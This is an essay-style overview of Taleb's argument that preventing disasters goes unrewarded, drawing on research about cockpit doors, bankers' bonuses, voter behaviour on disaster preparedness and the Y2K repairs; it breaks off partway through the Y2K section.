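# The Black Swan ethical problem: why preventing disasters goes unrewarded

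## Taleb's argument: no credit for prevention, pay before the loss

The Black Swan ethical problem is Nassim Nicholas Taleb's name for how societies reward people who respond to rare disasters with praise, money and office, but give little to those who prevent them, because no one sees a disaster that did not happen. Taleb, a former trader and professor of risk engineering at New York University, put the idea forward in *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events and how badly people account for them. In later columns and papers he made the related argument that bankers and fund managers who take hidden risks are paid in the quiet years and keep the money when the losses come.

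In the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb gives a Black Swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Afterward, people make up explanations that make it seem predictable. Whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. Taleb notes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

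The *Glossary* of the 2007 edition defines the ethical problem as "an asymmetry between the rewards of those who prevent and those who cure", which Taleb attributes to the "nonrepeatable" character of Black Swans. Most of the argument depends on this nonrepeatability. A doctor who vaccinates ten thousand children can compare them with unvaccinated children elsewhere, but someone who prevents a one-off event has no second case to show what would have happened without the measure.

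### The legislator and the cockpit door

In Taleb's thought experiment, a legislator of unusual courage and vision pushes through a law requiring a bulletproof, continuously locked door in every airliner cockpit. The law takes effect on September 10, 2001. He knows of no specific plot and is acting just in case terrorists decide to fly planes into the World Trade Center. The doors are expensive for already struggling airlines, and flight crews dislike them because they complicate their work.

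The next morning nothing happens, so no one can observe any benefit from the law. The public sees a superfluous rule that squandered money, and voters, with the pilots' help, "might well boot him out of office". He gets no statue, and his obituary doesn't mention the law. He retires depressed and dies believing that he achieved nothing.

In the real aftermath, Taleb writes, recognition went to people shown on television performing heroic acts and to people who managed to give that impression. Taleb's example of the second group is Richard Grasso, then chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, who by Taleb's account only had to ring the opening bell on camera and received a bonus worth several thousand average salaries. Taleb suspects that a central banker who avoids a recession likewise gets less thanks than one who happens to be in office during a recovery.

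This story differs from ordinary ingratitude because the legislator himself doesn't know what he did. An inventor whose employer takes the credit can at least protest, but the legislator doesn't know that there was a plot. Such people, Taleb writes, "did not even know that they were making a contribution". Taleb says he would like to go to the man's funeral but can't find him. This also makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who looks for unrewarded preventers will find only those whose success left some trace, and they are the ones with the best chance of a reward.

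### What real cockpit doors did

Regulators did order such doors after the attacks, which allows a partial check on the example. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave the operators of more than 6,000 aircraft until April 9, 2003, to install them. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, put the price at $30,000 to $50,000 a door and the yearly cost, including fuel to carry the extra weight, at about $40 million.

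To estimate the benefit, they assumed that without new security an attack on the scale of 2001 would recur once a decade, an average of 300 deaths a year. They credited intelligence, screening and other measures before boarding with removing half of that risk. They divided the other half equally between hardened doors, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals, the armed officers on some flights. By this estimate, the doors remove 16.67% of the risk and save 50 lives a year, at a cost of $800,000 per life saved. American regulators typically accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and in this estimate ride on one threatened flight in ten, which makes their cost $180 million per life saved.

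On these figures, the imaginary legislator deserved credit for the doors. Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that the division of the risk is guesswork, but the result does not depend much on it. At $10 million a life, the doors would be worth buying even if they removed only 1.33% of the risk. The assumed frequency of attacks matters more. If everything else stays the same, the doors pass the $10 million test if such an attack would happen at least once in about 125 years, and the $1 million test if it would happen at least once in about 12 years.

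Stewart and Mueller point out that hijackers had killed nobody inside the United States in the years before 2001, so on September 10 one could have defended an estimate of zero expected deaths, or close to it. At zero, cockpit doors would not be worth buying at any price. Taleb blames the legislator's fate on human superficiality and unfairness, but voters who throw him out may be weighing the costs and benefits correctly with the only data they have.

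The doors also might not have worked. Taleb says they would certainly have prevented the attacks, though he grants that something else might have happened. Stewart and Mueller quote the pilot Patrick Smith, who argues that the hijackers' real advantage was what people expected of a hijacking. Decades of hijackings had ended in negotiation on the ground, and airlines trained crews in passive resistance. A crew that followed its training might have opened a locked door to a man holding a knife to a flight attendant. So even someone who knew every detail of the plot could dispute whether locked doors would have stopped it.

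Besides costing money, the doors have since contributed to deaths. On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit at 9:30:24, according to the timeline in *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer requesting entry sounded at 9:34:31. A minute later, somebody began knocking on the door, and the knocking lasted three and a half minutes. The crash killed 150 people (Carrier Management, 2016). The BEA found in *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* that security requirements for intruder-resistant doors had made it impossible to get into the cockpit before impact.

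Seven years earlier, Stewart and Mueller had cited the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that a hijacker who captured a bulletproof cockpit would be "turning a security countermeasure into a vulnerability", though they did not find the scenario very plausible. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reported that the BEA left the door rules unchanged after the crash, reasoning that no system can protect against threats from both sides of the door. FlightGlobal reported that the European Aviation Safety Agency kept its advice that two people should be in the cockpit at all times.

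The 150 deaths in the Germanwings crash equal roughly three years of the lives that cockpit doors save in the United States, by Stewart and Mueller's estimate, so the crash does not overturn their conclusion. Taleb's asymmetry applies here too, because we know who died in the crash but cannot identify anyone the doors may have saved. The case also gives a reason to be careful with Taleb's argument, since someone defending a useless or harmful precaution can appeal to invisible benefits just as easily as someone defending a good one.

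### Pay before the loss

The glossary entry covers credit but not pay. The book does describe much of finance as "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller", meaning that it makes small gains nearly all the time while risking a horrendous loss. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* highlights this image and adds an example of two bankers. One makes 10% a year until the market falls and bankrupts her, while the other makes 8% and is safe. Anyone who judges them on five good years will give all their money to the first.

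Taleb (2009), in *How bank bonuses let us all down*, a newspaper column written during the financial crisis, also compares two bankers. The first soundly earns a dollar a year. The second earns two dollars a year through complicated transactions that will eventually lose everything they made and more. For seven or eight years the second collects larger bonuses, and competition may drive the first out of business. After the loss, nobody asks for the bonuses back. Taleb observes that banks pay bonuses yearly while blowups come every five to 20 years, which makes it profitable to accumulate positions that rarely lose money.

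Traders call this a "free option". An option lets its holder gain if prices move one way without losing if they move the other, and the holder normally has to pay for it. The banker gets one for nothing, and when the bank is too big to fail, taxpayers bear the loss, which makes them the option's unpaid sellers. Taleb's example was Robert Rubin, the former US Treasury secretary, who had earned close to $115 million from Citigroup. Nobody had yet attempted a clawback, which would have made him return some of that pay because of losses that appeared later.

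Taleb wanted to nationalise the part of banking that works as a utility. CJR's *One Black Swan You'll Never See* (2009) praised his diagnosis but dismissed this remedy, preferring strict limits on debt and bonuses that come due only after several years. By 2011 Taleb wanted to abolish bankers' bonuses, according to Boing Boing's *Taleb* (2011), because they invite bankers to hide the risk of what he had called "black swan" events. This partly conflicts with the 2009 column, which mocks bankers who blame a "black swan" for their losses. The remark about victims and perpetrators resolves the conflict, because a loss can be a Black Swan for the depositor even when it was a known hazard for the banker who sold the risk.

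A simple example shows how much the free option can be worth. A fund holds $100 million. Each year it has a 90% chance of gaining 10% and a 10% chance of losing everything. Investors withdraw the gains, so each year starts again from $100 million, and a loss ends the fund. Before fees, investors lose an average of $1 million in each year the fund operates (0.9 times a $10 million gain, less 0.1 times a $100 million loss). The manager takes 20% of gains, or $2 million in a good year. His chance of collecting is 90% in the first year and 81% in the second, falling to 59% in the fifth, so his expected pay over five years is about $7.4 million. A rival who earns a safe 2% for her investors on the same terms gets $400,000 a year, or $2 million over five years.

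The obvious reform is to hold all fees for five years and cancel them if the fund fails. The risky manager then has a 59% chance of receiving $10 million, so his expected pay is still $5.9 million. Since the fund has a 41% chance of failing, he would have to pay a penalty of more than about $9.5 million after a loss to bring his expected pay below the rival's $2 million.

| Contract | Risky manager's expected pay | Safe manager's expected pay |
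|---|---|---|
| 20% of gains, due every year | $7.4 million | $2 million |
| The same fees, held for five years and cancelled after a loss | $5.9 million | $2 million |
| The same, with a further $9.5 million penalty after a loss | about $2 million | $2 million |

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, put the mechanism into a formula. If the manager stays in business until the first loss, expected pay is approximately

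γ × E⁺ × F⁺ / (1 − F⁺)

where γ is the manager's share of gains, E⁺ the average gain in a good period and F⁺ the probability of a good period. For the fund above, with no five-year limit, that gives 0.2 × $10 million × 9, or $18 million. The size of the loss appears nowhere in the formula. If the manager borrowed, and a bad year cost other people $1 billion instead of $100 million, his expected pay would be exactly the same. It also pays him to make losses rarer and larger, which is how tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, builds up. If success attracts new money, the fund is at its biggest when the blowup comes. Taleb and Sandis point to IndyMac, a firm that failed in the subprime crisis, whose risks kept growing for as long as no losses appeared.

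Taleb and Sandis propose a rule they call skin in the game, under which anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. They trace it to Hammurabi's code, which put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner, though they accept that a financial penalty can replace the punishment. The rule is supposed to deter people from taking dangerous risks and to remove those who take them anyway. Reckless drivers are eventually removed from the road by their own accidents, but a forecaster who suffers no harm from his mistakes can keep making them. Taleb and Sandis call the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they cite evidence that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies take more risk as a result.

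### Why better contracts only partly help

The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young were more pessimistic about contracts. Their paper *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007) describes an imaginary manager called Oz, who has $100 million of clients' money and no talent. Oz sells 111 options for $100,000 each. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if a particular event, which has a 10% probability, occurs within the year. He invests all the money in Treasury bills at 4% to cover what he might owe. There is a 90% chance that he owes nothing and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. Otherwise he pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with only the interest. With the usual fees of 2% of the fund and 20% of the excess gains, he can expect to earn more than $19 million over five years, with a 59% chance of not being found out in that time.

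Even if Oz honestly believes that the event is less likely than the market thinks, the outcome for investors is the same as if he were a crook. Project Syndicate's *Hedge funds the sting is in the tail* makes this point about the same example. Investors "see what happened, not what could have happened". Like the voters who dismissed the legislator, they can't tell from a quiet year whether somebody averted a disaster or somebody is being paid to risk one.

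Foster and Young proved more generally that a manager without skill can imitate any record of excess returns with a probability of one divided by the total growth in that record. Ten years at 3% above the benchmark multiply money by 1.34, so an unskilled manager can match that record 74% of the time. Very long and very good records are harder to fake (the probability is 3% for 20 years at 20% above the benchmark), but few investors can wait that long. The published version of their paper, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions, and that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

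A fee without a penalty fails because the impostor has nothing to lose. But to make a penalty enforceable, the manager must lock the money away in advance. Suppose the impostor tries to produce a record of 10% a year for five years with fairly priced bets, which are slightly better than those of the fund above. He has a 62% chance of surviving, so a $10 million fee due at the end is worth $6.2 million to him, and a penalty of about $16.4 million cancels that. But a manager who really can earn 10% a year gives up 61% growth on the $16.4 million while it sits in escrow. She loses $10 million, her whole fee, so the penalty that deters the impostor also deters her. The $9.5 million in the earlier example only has to make a given manager prefer the safe strategy, which is easier than keeping impostors out.

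Foster and Young also doubt the value of making managers invest in their own funds, which Taleb and Sandis recommend. A manager can cancel out the stake with private trades, and even if he can't, it may deter him little. If the manager of the risky fund adds $10 million of his own, his expected loss on it is $100,000 a year, against expected fees of $1.8 million. A person who dreads ruin would still hesitate, and Taleb's rule is strongest for such a person. Foster and Young reply that caution would only change how high a return he chooses to fake.

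Matsushima (2010), in *Incentives in Hedge Funds*, showed that the impossibility result depends on the absence of a capital gains tax. Such a tax reduces what a skilled manager could earn on her private money, and so reduces what she gives up by locking it away. An impostor has no real gains to tax, so the tax doesn't reduce his sacrifice. With a suitable tax rate and a fee that rises with gains and falls with losses, skilled managers enter and impostors stay out. In one version of the model, the penalty for losses is unnecessary if the manager pools a large enough personal stake with the investors' money. Both solutions still make the manager share the losses, so they don't justify the ordinary bonus.

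### Who is wronged

In his prologue, Taleb complains mainly on behalf of the preventer, who saved lives and got nothing for it. One way to judge that complaint comes from Taleb and Sandis's discussion of moral luck, the puzzle of whether chance can make one person more blameworthy than another. Suppose two drivers are equally reckless, but one kills a pedestrian and the other gets home. Taleb and Sandis hold that their recklessness is equally bad, because both took the risk of killing someone. The same reasoning should apply to credit. Imagine a second legislator who passes the same law in a world where there is no plot. Both legislators made the same decision on the same information, so both deserve the same thanks. Credit then depends on whether the precaution was a sensible bet when they made it, and Taleb himself calls the legislator's law "lunacy".

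The complaint on behalf of future victims holds even if the preventer deserves nothing, because fewer people will attempt prevention if it goes unrewarded, and others will die. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, a 2016 paper by Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes a related argument. It compares two kinds of danger with the same expected number of deaths. In one, many small accidents produce a fairly predictable death toll. In the other, probably nobody dies, but there is a small chance that a great many people do. Society often takes less care over the second kind. Common methods underestimate small probabilities, and people and institutions can have rational incentives to treat such risks as smaller than they are. Lipsitch and colleagues find no ethical reason for the difference and call the result a market failure.

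One complaint can hold without the other. A legislator who doesn't care about recognition and would pass the law again is treated unjustly, but nobody dies as a result. An agency that pays its inspectors a decent salary whether or not anything happens may protect the public well even if the inspectors get no public recognition. The harm to victims is the more serious complaint, and the argument about pay concerns that harm. The manager of the risky fund not only escapes blame but also exposes other people to a loss and accepts responsibility only if it never comes. Taleb and Sandis consider this plainly immoral.

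Lipsitch and colleagues add that lives which are unpredictable for one decision-maker may become predictable across a whole society. A single cockpit-door law may never be needed to stop a hijacking, but a government that takes hundreds of precautions against different unlikely disasters can expect some of them to matter, and could reward the people responsible on that basis. Insurance works the same way, but insurers need at least rough odds to set a premium. By Taleb's definition, nothing in the past points to a Black Swan, so no insurer can quote a premium for one.

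## What elections, surveys, experiments and pay records show

Taleb's legislator is imaginary, but real governments spend money on preventing floods, fires and storms and then face the voters. These disasters recur, so they are not Black Swans, and voters are more likely to learn what prevention is worth. If voters still don't reward it, Taleb's claim about rarer disasters becomes more plausible.

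### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. They matched the results with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief was mostly direct payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood-control works, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. On average, each year from 1985 to 2004, disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage, and the federal government spent $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

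Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so their estimates come from counties where spending rose or fell by more than it did elsewhere. They also controlled for disaster damage and the previous vote. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Its estimate is slightly negative, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

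The savings that voters were ignoring can be estimated by comparing preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles with damage in the current one. Spending 1% more was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so the extra 1% prevented about $49.4 million in damage and cost $6.7 million, saving $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than four years, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. With 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the one before, and the total is about $15 per dollar spent.

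The standard error of this figure implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would make preparedness a good investment. The figure is also an average over past projects. Governments presumably start with the most urgent work, so the next dollar would save less than the average.

Healy and Malhotra also looked for the reason voters were indifferent to preparedness spending. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, so the problem is not simply that the benefits arrive under a later president. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, had no measurable effect, which is awkward for Taleb because everyone could see both the debris and its removal. Voters may therefore reward relief more than prevention partly because they prefer a cheque to a public service. There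 is too little data to test this, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

Relief spending and votes could be correlated even if relief won nobody over. Counties where the president's party had done one point better at the last election received 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra control for the previous vote, but an administration that sent money where its support was already growing would produce the same pattern. The lack of a measured effect from preparedness spending doesn't show what voters want either, because many of them probably never heard of it. Excluding grants to fire departments, which mostly concerned terrorism, this spending came to between $0.53 and $1.59 a person over three years. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran a well-publicised preparedness programme, Project Impact, in 57 communities. The Democrats, who then held the presidency,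 did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere, relative to the previous election. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, since the communities may have differed in other ways.

### When ignoring prevention makes sense

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which fully rational voters behave the same way. Voters in the model can see a disaster and the relief that follows, but they don't know how likely the disaster was beforehand or which politicians are corrupt. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention projects that nobody needs.

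Suppose that half of all mayors are corrupt and that floods threaten one town in five. Honest mayors build a levee only where there is a threat, while corrupt ones build everywhere for the kickbacks. In 100 towns, the 50 honest mayors build 10 levees and the 50 corrupt mayors build 50. A voter who sees a new levee and can't judge the threat should put the odds that the mayor is corrupt at five to one. The challenger has an even chance of being honest, so the voter should choose the challenger. Mayors who want to keep their jobs then stop building, including honest mayors in towns that will flood. Voters know they are getting too little protection, but they re-elect nearly everyone because a mayor who builds nothing gives them no reason for suspicion.

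In Fishman and Klunover's model (*To Act or not to Act?*, 2020), a competent politician knows the real probability of a disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average. After a preventive measure, the public may never learn whether it was necessary. If voters judge only whether the last decision now looks right, a politician who did nothing loses office if disaster strikes, and one who acted loses office if it emerges that there was no threat. A competent politician then acts when the probability of disaster is above one half if the truth always comes out, above one third if it comes out half the time, and above zero if it never comes out.

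In this model, the invisibility of the averted disaster helps the politician who prevents it because voters assume she had a reason to act, whereas Taleb's legislator loses office because his voters assume he had none. The result holds only if voters don't look too far ahead. If they also judge the politician's competence by her decision, a competent politician ignores her own information, and competent and incompetent politicians alike either always act or never act. The model also assumes that voters aren't predisposed against prevention.

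These models at least undermine the claim that such voting patterns show voters are stupid. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018), by Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, makes the same point about disasters. A flood that no politician caused can still change a rational person's vote, because it gives voters a chance to learn how the incumbent performs.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that suspicion hinders prevention. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* (2022) describes a laboratory game by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, in which thirty students in groups of five used real money to prevent simulated disasters. Leaders knew what prevention cost and could exaggerate it to the other players. When leaders could keep the excess, the others trusted them less and contributed less.

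*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) reports a November 2018 experiment in which 810 people in flood-prone villages of southern Malawi chose between imaginary parliamentary candidates, six pairs each. The descriptions randomly varied whether a candidate had worked on a preparedness plan, whether the plan had limited flood damage, what relief the candidate had provided, and whether a court had convicted him of corruption. Respondents rewarded work on relief more than work on preparedness, but when the plan had actually limited the damage, they rewarded that about as much as a donation of relief funds. A corruption conviction didn't measurably change the reward for preparedness work, so Hartmann attributes the preference for relief work to a general expectation that preparedness won't work. The experiment isn't a direct test of Gailmard and Patty, because their model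 depends on voters not knowing such things as whether a flood will come or whether a candidate is corrupt, and Hartmann's respondents already knew that a flood had come and whether the candidate had a conviction.

The Malawian result is encouraging for people who prevent disasters. But Hartmann told participants that the plan had worked, which Taleb's voters don't know and real voters have to work out for themselves.

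### What people say they want

Most Americans favour disaster prevention over relief when asked directly. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using online samples weighted to resemble the population. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust government also preferred prevention. Before the questionnaire mentioned either concept, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% relief.

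The survey also included an experiment with an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Respondents rated a governor who had raised taxes and made cuts elsewhere to spend more on either prevention or relief, and a governor who had avoided those costs by not spending more. Spending more on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

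To check this against real votes, Gilens and colleagues found 12 statewide ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were referendums that legislatures had put to voters at general elections, and 82% of those passed, compared with 75% of all such referendums. These results show that people will pay for prevention when they vote on it separately from other issues. The only candidates in the study were imaginary, so it does not establish that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention first, as Georgia Tech's account of the study, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, concludes.

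Georgia Tech also cites *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021), which asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino regard this as weak support because the share is statistically below half, while Gilens and colleagues regard it as strong support. Actual budgets fit better with the view that support is strong, since by Bechtel and Mannino's own count the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010. But people with no firm opinion often split money evenly, so the 48% may reflect indifference as much as enthusiasm. In the same survey, more than 30% of respondents opposed or were undecided about a dam that would cost $2 million and prevent about $20 million of flood damage.

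Bechtel and Mannino found no sign that people who have lived through a disaster value preparedness more, whether they measured experience by respondents' reports about their own households or by county records of injuries and damage. Patience predicted support for preparedness better than experience did. Reading that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion led respondents to give preparedness $5 million to $6 million more than others did, a small increase compared with the claimed saving.

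Voters can sincerely support disaster preparedness and still not reward it in elections. In a referendum they decide one question, but in a presidential election they judge flood defences along with everything else a government does. Farmers also know when they have received a relief cheque, but if their fields don't flood, they may not know that anyone reinforced the riverbank. Politicians may make this lack of awareness worse. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. If so, they have little reason to publicise preparedness work, even though voters need to know about it to reward it.

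The surveys are only a partial answer to Taleb. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention for respondents as spending to prevent a future disaster, which implies that the spending works. Taleb's legislator, by contrast, faces voters who have paid for the cockpit doors, seen no hijacking and doubt that one would ever have happened.

### Credit inside organisations

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman (2001) found that companies often fail to reward prevention, though this should be easier for them than for electorates because a factory manager can count breakdowns and compare machines. Their article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* draws on case studies of companies that tried to improve how they worked. A team that has fallen behind can work longer hours or spend time on maintenance, training and better methods. Skipping maintenance raises output at once, because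 a machine rarely fails the day after a missed service. Later the breakdowns multiply, output drops, and the team has even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap.

Managers in the trap tend to wrongly blame falling output on workers' attitudes. They also notice the engineer who rescues a late project more readily than the one whose project was never late. This evidence comes from case histories and simulations, which show how preventers lose out but not how often. Prevention can go unrewarded even when failures are common, as breakdowns are, because the delay between maintenance and its benefit is enough to hide the connection.

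In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested the opposite case, in which a manager neglects a danger and is lucky. Participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions under time pressure. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or survived a serious problem only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after this near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

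Dillon and Tinsley's participants treated a near miss as a success, although it should be the best evidence for someone trying to prevent a disaster, since it reveals the danger without the damage. An organisation that judges people this way will promote managers who take hidden risks as long as they stay lucky, even if it never pays bonuses.

### What bankers kept after 2008

Taleb's complaint that people collect their pay before the loss and keep it afterward is easier to check, because American companies have to disclose what their top executives earn and when they sell shares. *The Wages of Failure* (Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, 2010) examined pay at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman through cash bonuses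 and share sales, considerably more than their shares had been worth at the start. They lost a great deal on paper in 2008 but still finished the period well ahead, while shareholders who had held on lost nearly everything. These findings undercut the argument, common after the collapses, that pay could not have encouraged the risks because the banks' leaders had lost their fortunes too.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied the chief executives of nearly a hundred banks. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake alongside shareholders did no better in the crisis than other banks, and by some measures did worse. If poor incentives had caused the losses, these banks should have done better. Banks that paid their chiefs more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse than others. The chiefs did not sell their shares ahead of the crash,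 and many suffered enormous losses.

The two findings are compatible. An executive who sells some shares every year, with no idea that a crash is coming, can make a fortune and still lose heavily on the rest. Taleb's mechanism doesn't require bad faith, only that executives are paid before the losses arrive, and Bebchuk and colleagues confirm that this happened at two firms. They don't show that the timing of the pay caused the risk-taking, and they chose firms that had failed. The executives would also have been even richer if the firms had survived.

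Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result counts more against Taleb's remedy. Skin in the game should have made the bank chiefs with the largest stakes more careful, but it apparently didn't. They may have believed that the investments were sound, in which case a bigger stake would only have increased their confidence. Shareholders in a heavily indebted bank also keep the gains from a gamble and pass the worst losses to lenders and taxpayers, so an executive who thinks like a shareholder may want more risk. Taleb's rule would expose executives to the harm they do to outsiders, which ordinary shareholdings don't do.

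### Too much prevention, after the fact

Demand for prevention can rise abruptly after a disaster. In January 2005 California's water department warned about the state's levees, and experts called the situation a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Healy and Malhotra report that in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote. This interest can also fade. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as their top concern, although the two questions differed slightly.

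The attacks of September 11 had a similar effect on federal budgets. Spending to prepare for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the 2000 election cycle to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle. With grants to fire departments included, most of which were related to terrorism, the total rose to $3.55. Politicians can evidently win support for preventing a kind of disaster that voters have just seen, and they may then prepare for that kind and prepare less for others.

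John Mueller and Mark Stewart, whose figures supported the case for cockpit doors, think that this reaction can do more damage than neglect. In *The curse of the Black Swan* (2016) they argue that people treat an extreme event as a sign of what is coming when it may be an aberration, and that much of its impact comes from the response. Their earlier book *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) estimated that American spending on domestic security rose by more than $1 trillion in the decade after the September 11 attacks. To justify the yearly cost, the extra measures would have needed to stop 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010. Officials can always reply that their measures deterred plots nobody heard about, but justifying the cost this way would require more than four deterred plots a day.

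## Y2K and the prevention paradox: judging a disaster that did not happen

Officials who say their measures deterred unknown plots may be right, but the absence of an attack can't prove it. The most expensive example of this uncertainty is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, a flaw in how computers stored dates. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it before January 1, 2000. Very little went wrong that day, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

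### Rose's paradox and the one that took its name

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the "prevention paradox" in 1981 as the fact that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. People often use the term in a different sense in such disputes.

Rose's figures on Down's syndrome show how this happens. The risk was 34.6 per 1,000 births for mothers aged 45 or over and 0.7 per 1,000 for mothers under 30. But the younger mothers had 78% of all births, so they had 51% of the babies with the syndrome. A measure aimed at them could prevent at most about half of all cases, while lowering each mother's risk by less than one in a thousand. Researchers still use the term "prevention paradox" this way. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that public support for such measures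 may be weak because they seem unrewarding to participants.

In the preparedness paradox, people prepare for a danger, it does little harm, and they wrongly conclude that it was never serious. Better evidence can correct that mistake, whereas Rose's paradox remains even when everyone knows the figures. Taleb's problem is that preventing disasters goes unrewarded, and the preparedness paradox is only one of its causes. For example, voters may accept that a levee was necessary and still choose a president for other reasons.

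People confused the names during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an April 2020 interview that CodeBlue quotes, the virologist Christian Drosten said that Germans saw hospitals coping and didn't understand why their shops had to shut. He called this "the prevention paradox", though it was the preparedness paradox. *COVID-19*, an article on health policy, went further and called the public's failure to value hidden benefits an example of Rose's paradox.

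### The bug and the repairs

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that early programmers stored only the last two digits of a year because storage was expensive and an 80-column punched card left little room. A program that read "00" as 1900 would get ages, expiry dates and interest wrong. In the late 1980s, the story goes, the stock system at Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, rejected tinned meat that expired in 2000 because it seemed to be nearly 90 years out of date. Unlike ordinary software faults, Y2K might make many systems fail at the same time, including chips embedded in lifts, factory controllers and oil platforms.

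The most thorough repair was to store years as four digits, but every program that exchanged dates with the repaired one then had to change too. A cheaper method, windowing, kept two digits and had the program read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. Many organisations bought new systems instead. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Automated tools later cut this to a few cents, which allowed companies and countries that started late to catch up cheaply.

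Nobody knows the total cost. Just after the rollover, Scientific American's *Y2What?* reported more than $250 billion worldwide, including more than $100 billion in the United States. Thomas gives a range of $300–500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor. The estimate for Australia was A$12 billion. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) suspects this is too high, because the federal government prepared more systematically than most of the country and spent only A$544 million.

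### The case that the repairs averted a disaster

Engineers who defend the repairs point to what happened in tests. In mid-1997 Chrysler turned the clocks at one assembly plant to December 31, 1999. The security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. When a Swedish utility ran the same test in 1998, its computers shut down a nuclear reactor. Britain's defence ministry found a fault that would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, collected these cases. He also cites an error on BP's oil platforms that, BP told the consultants, justified its whole programme.

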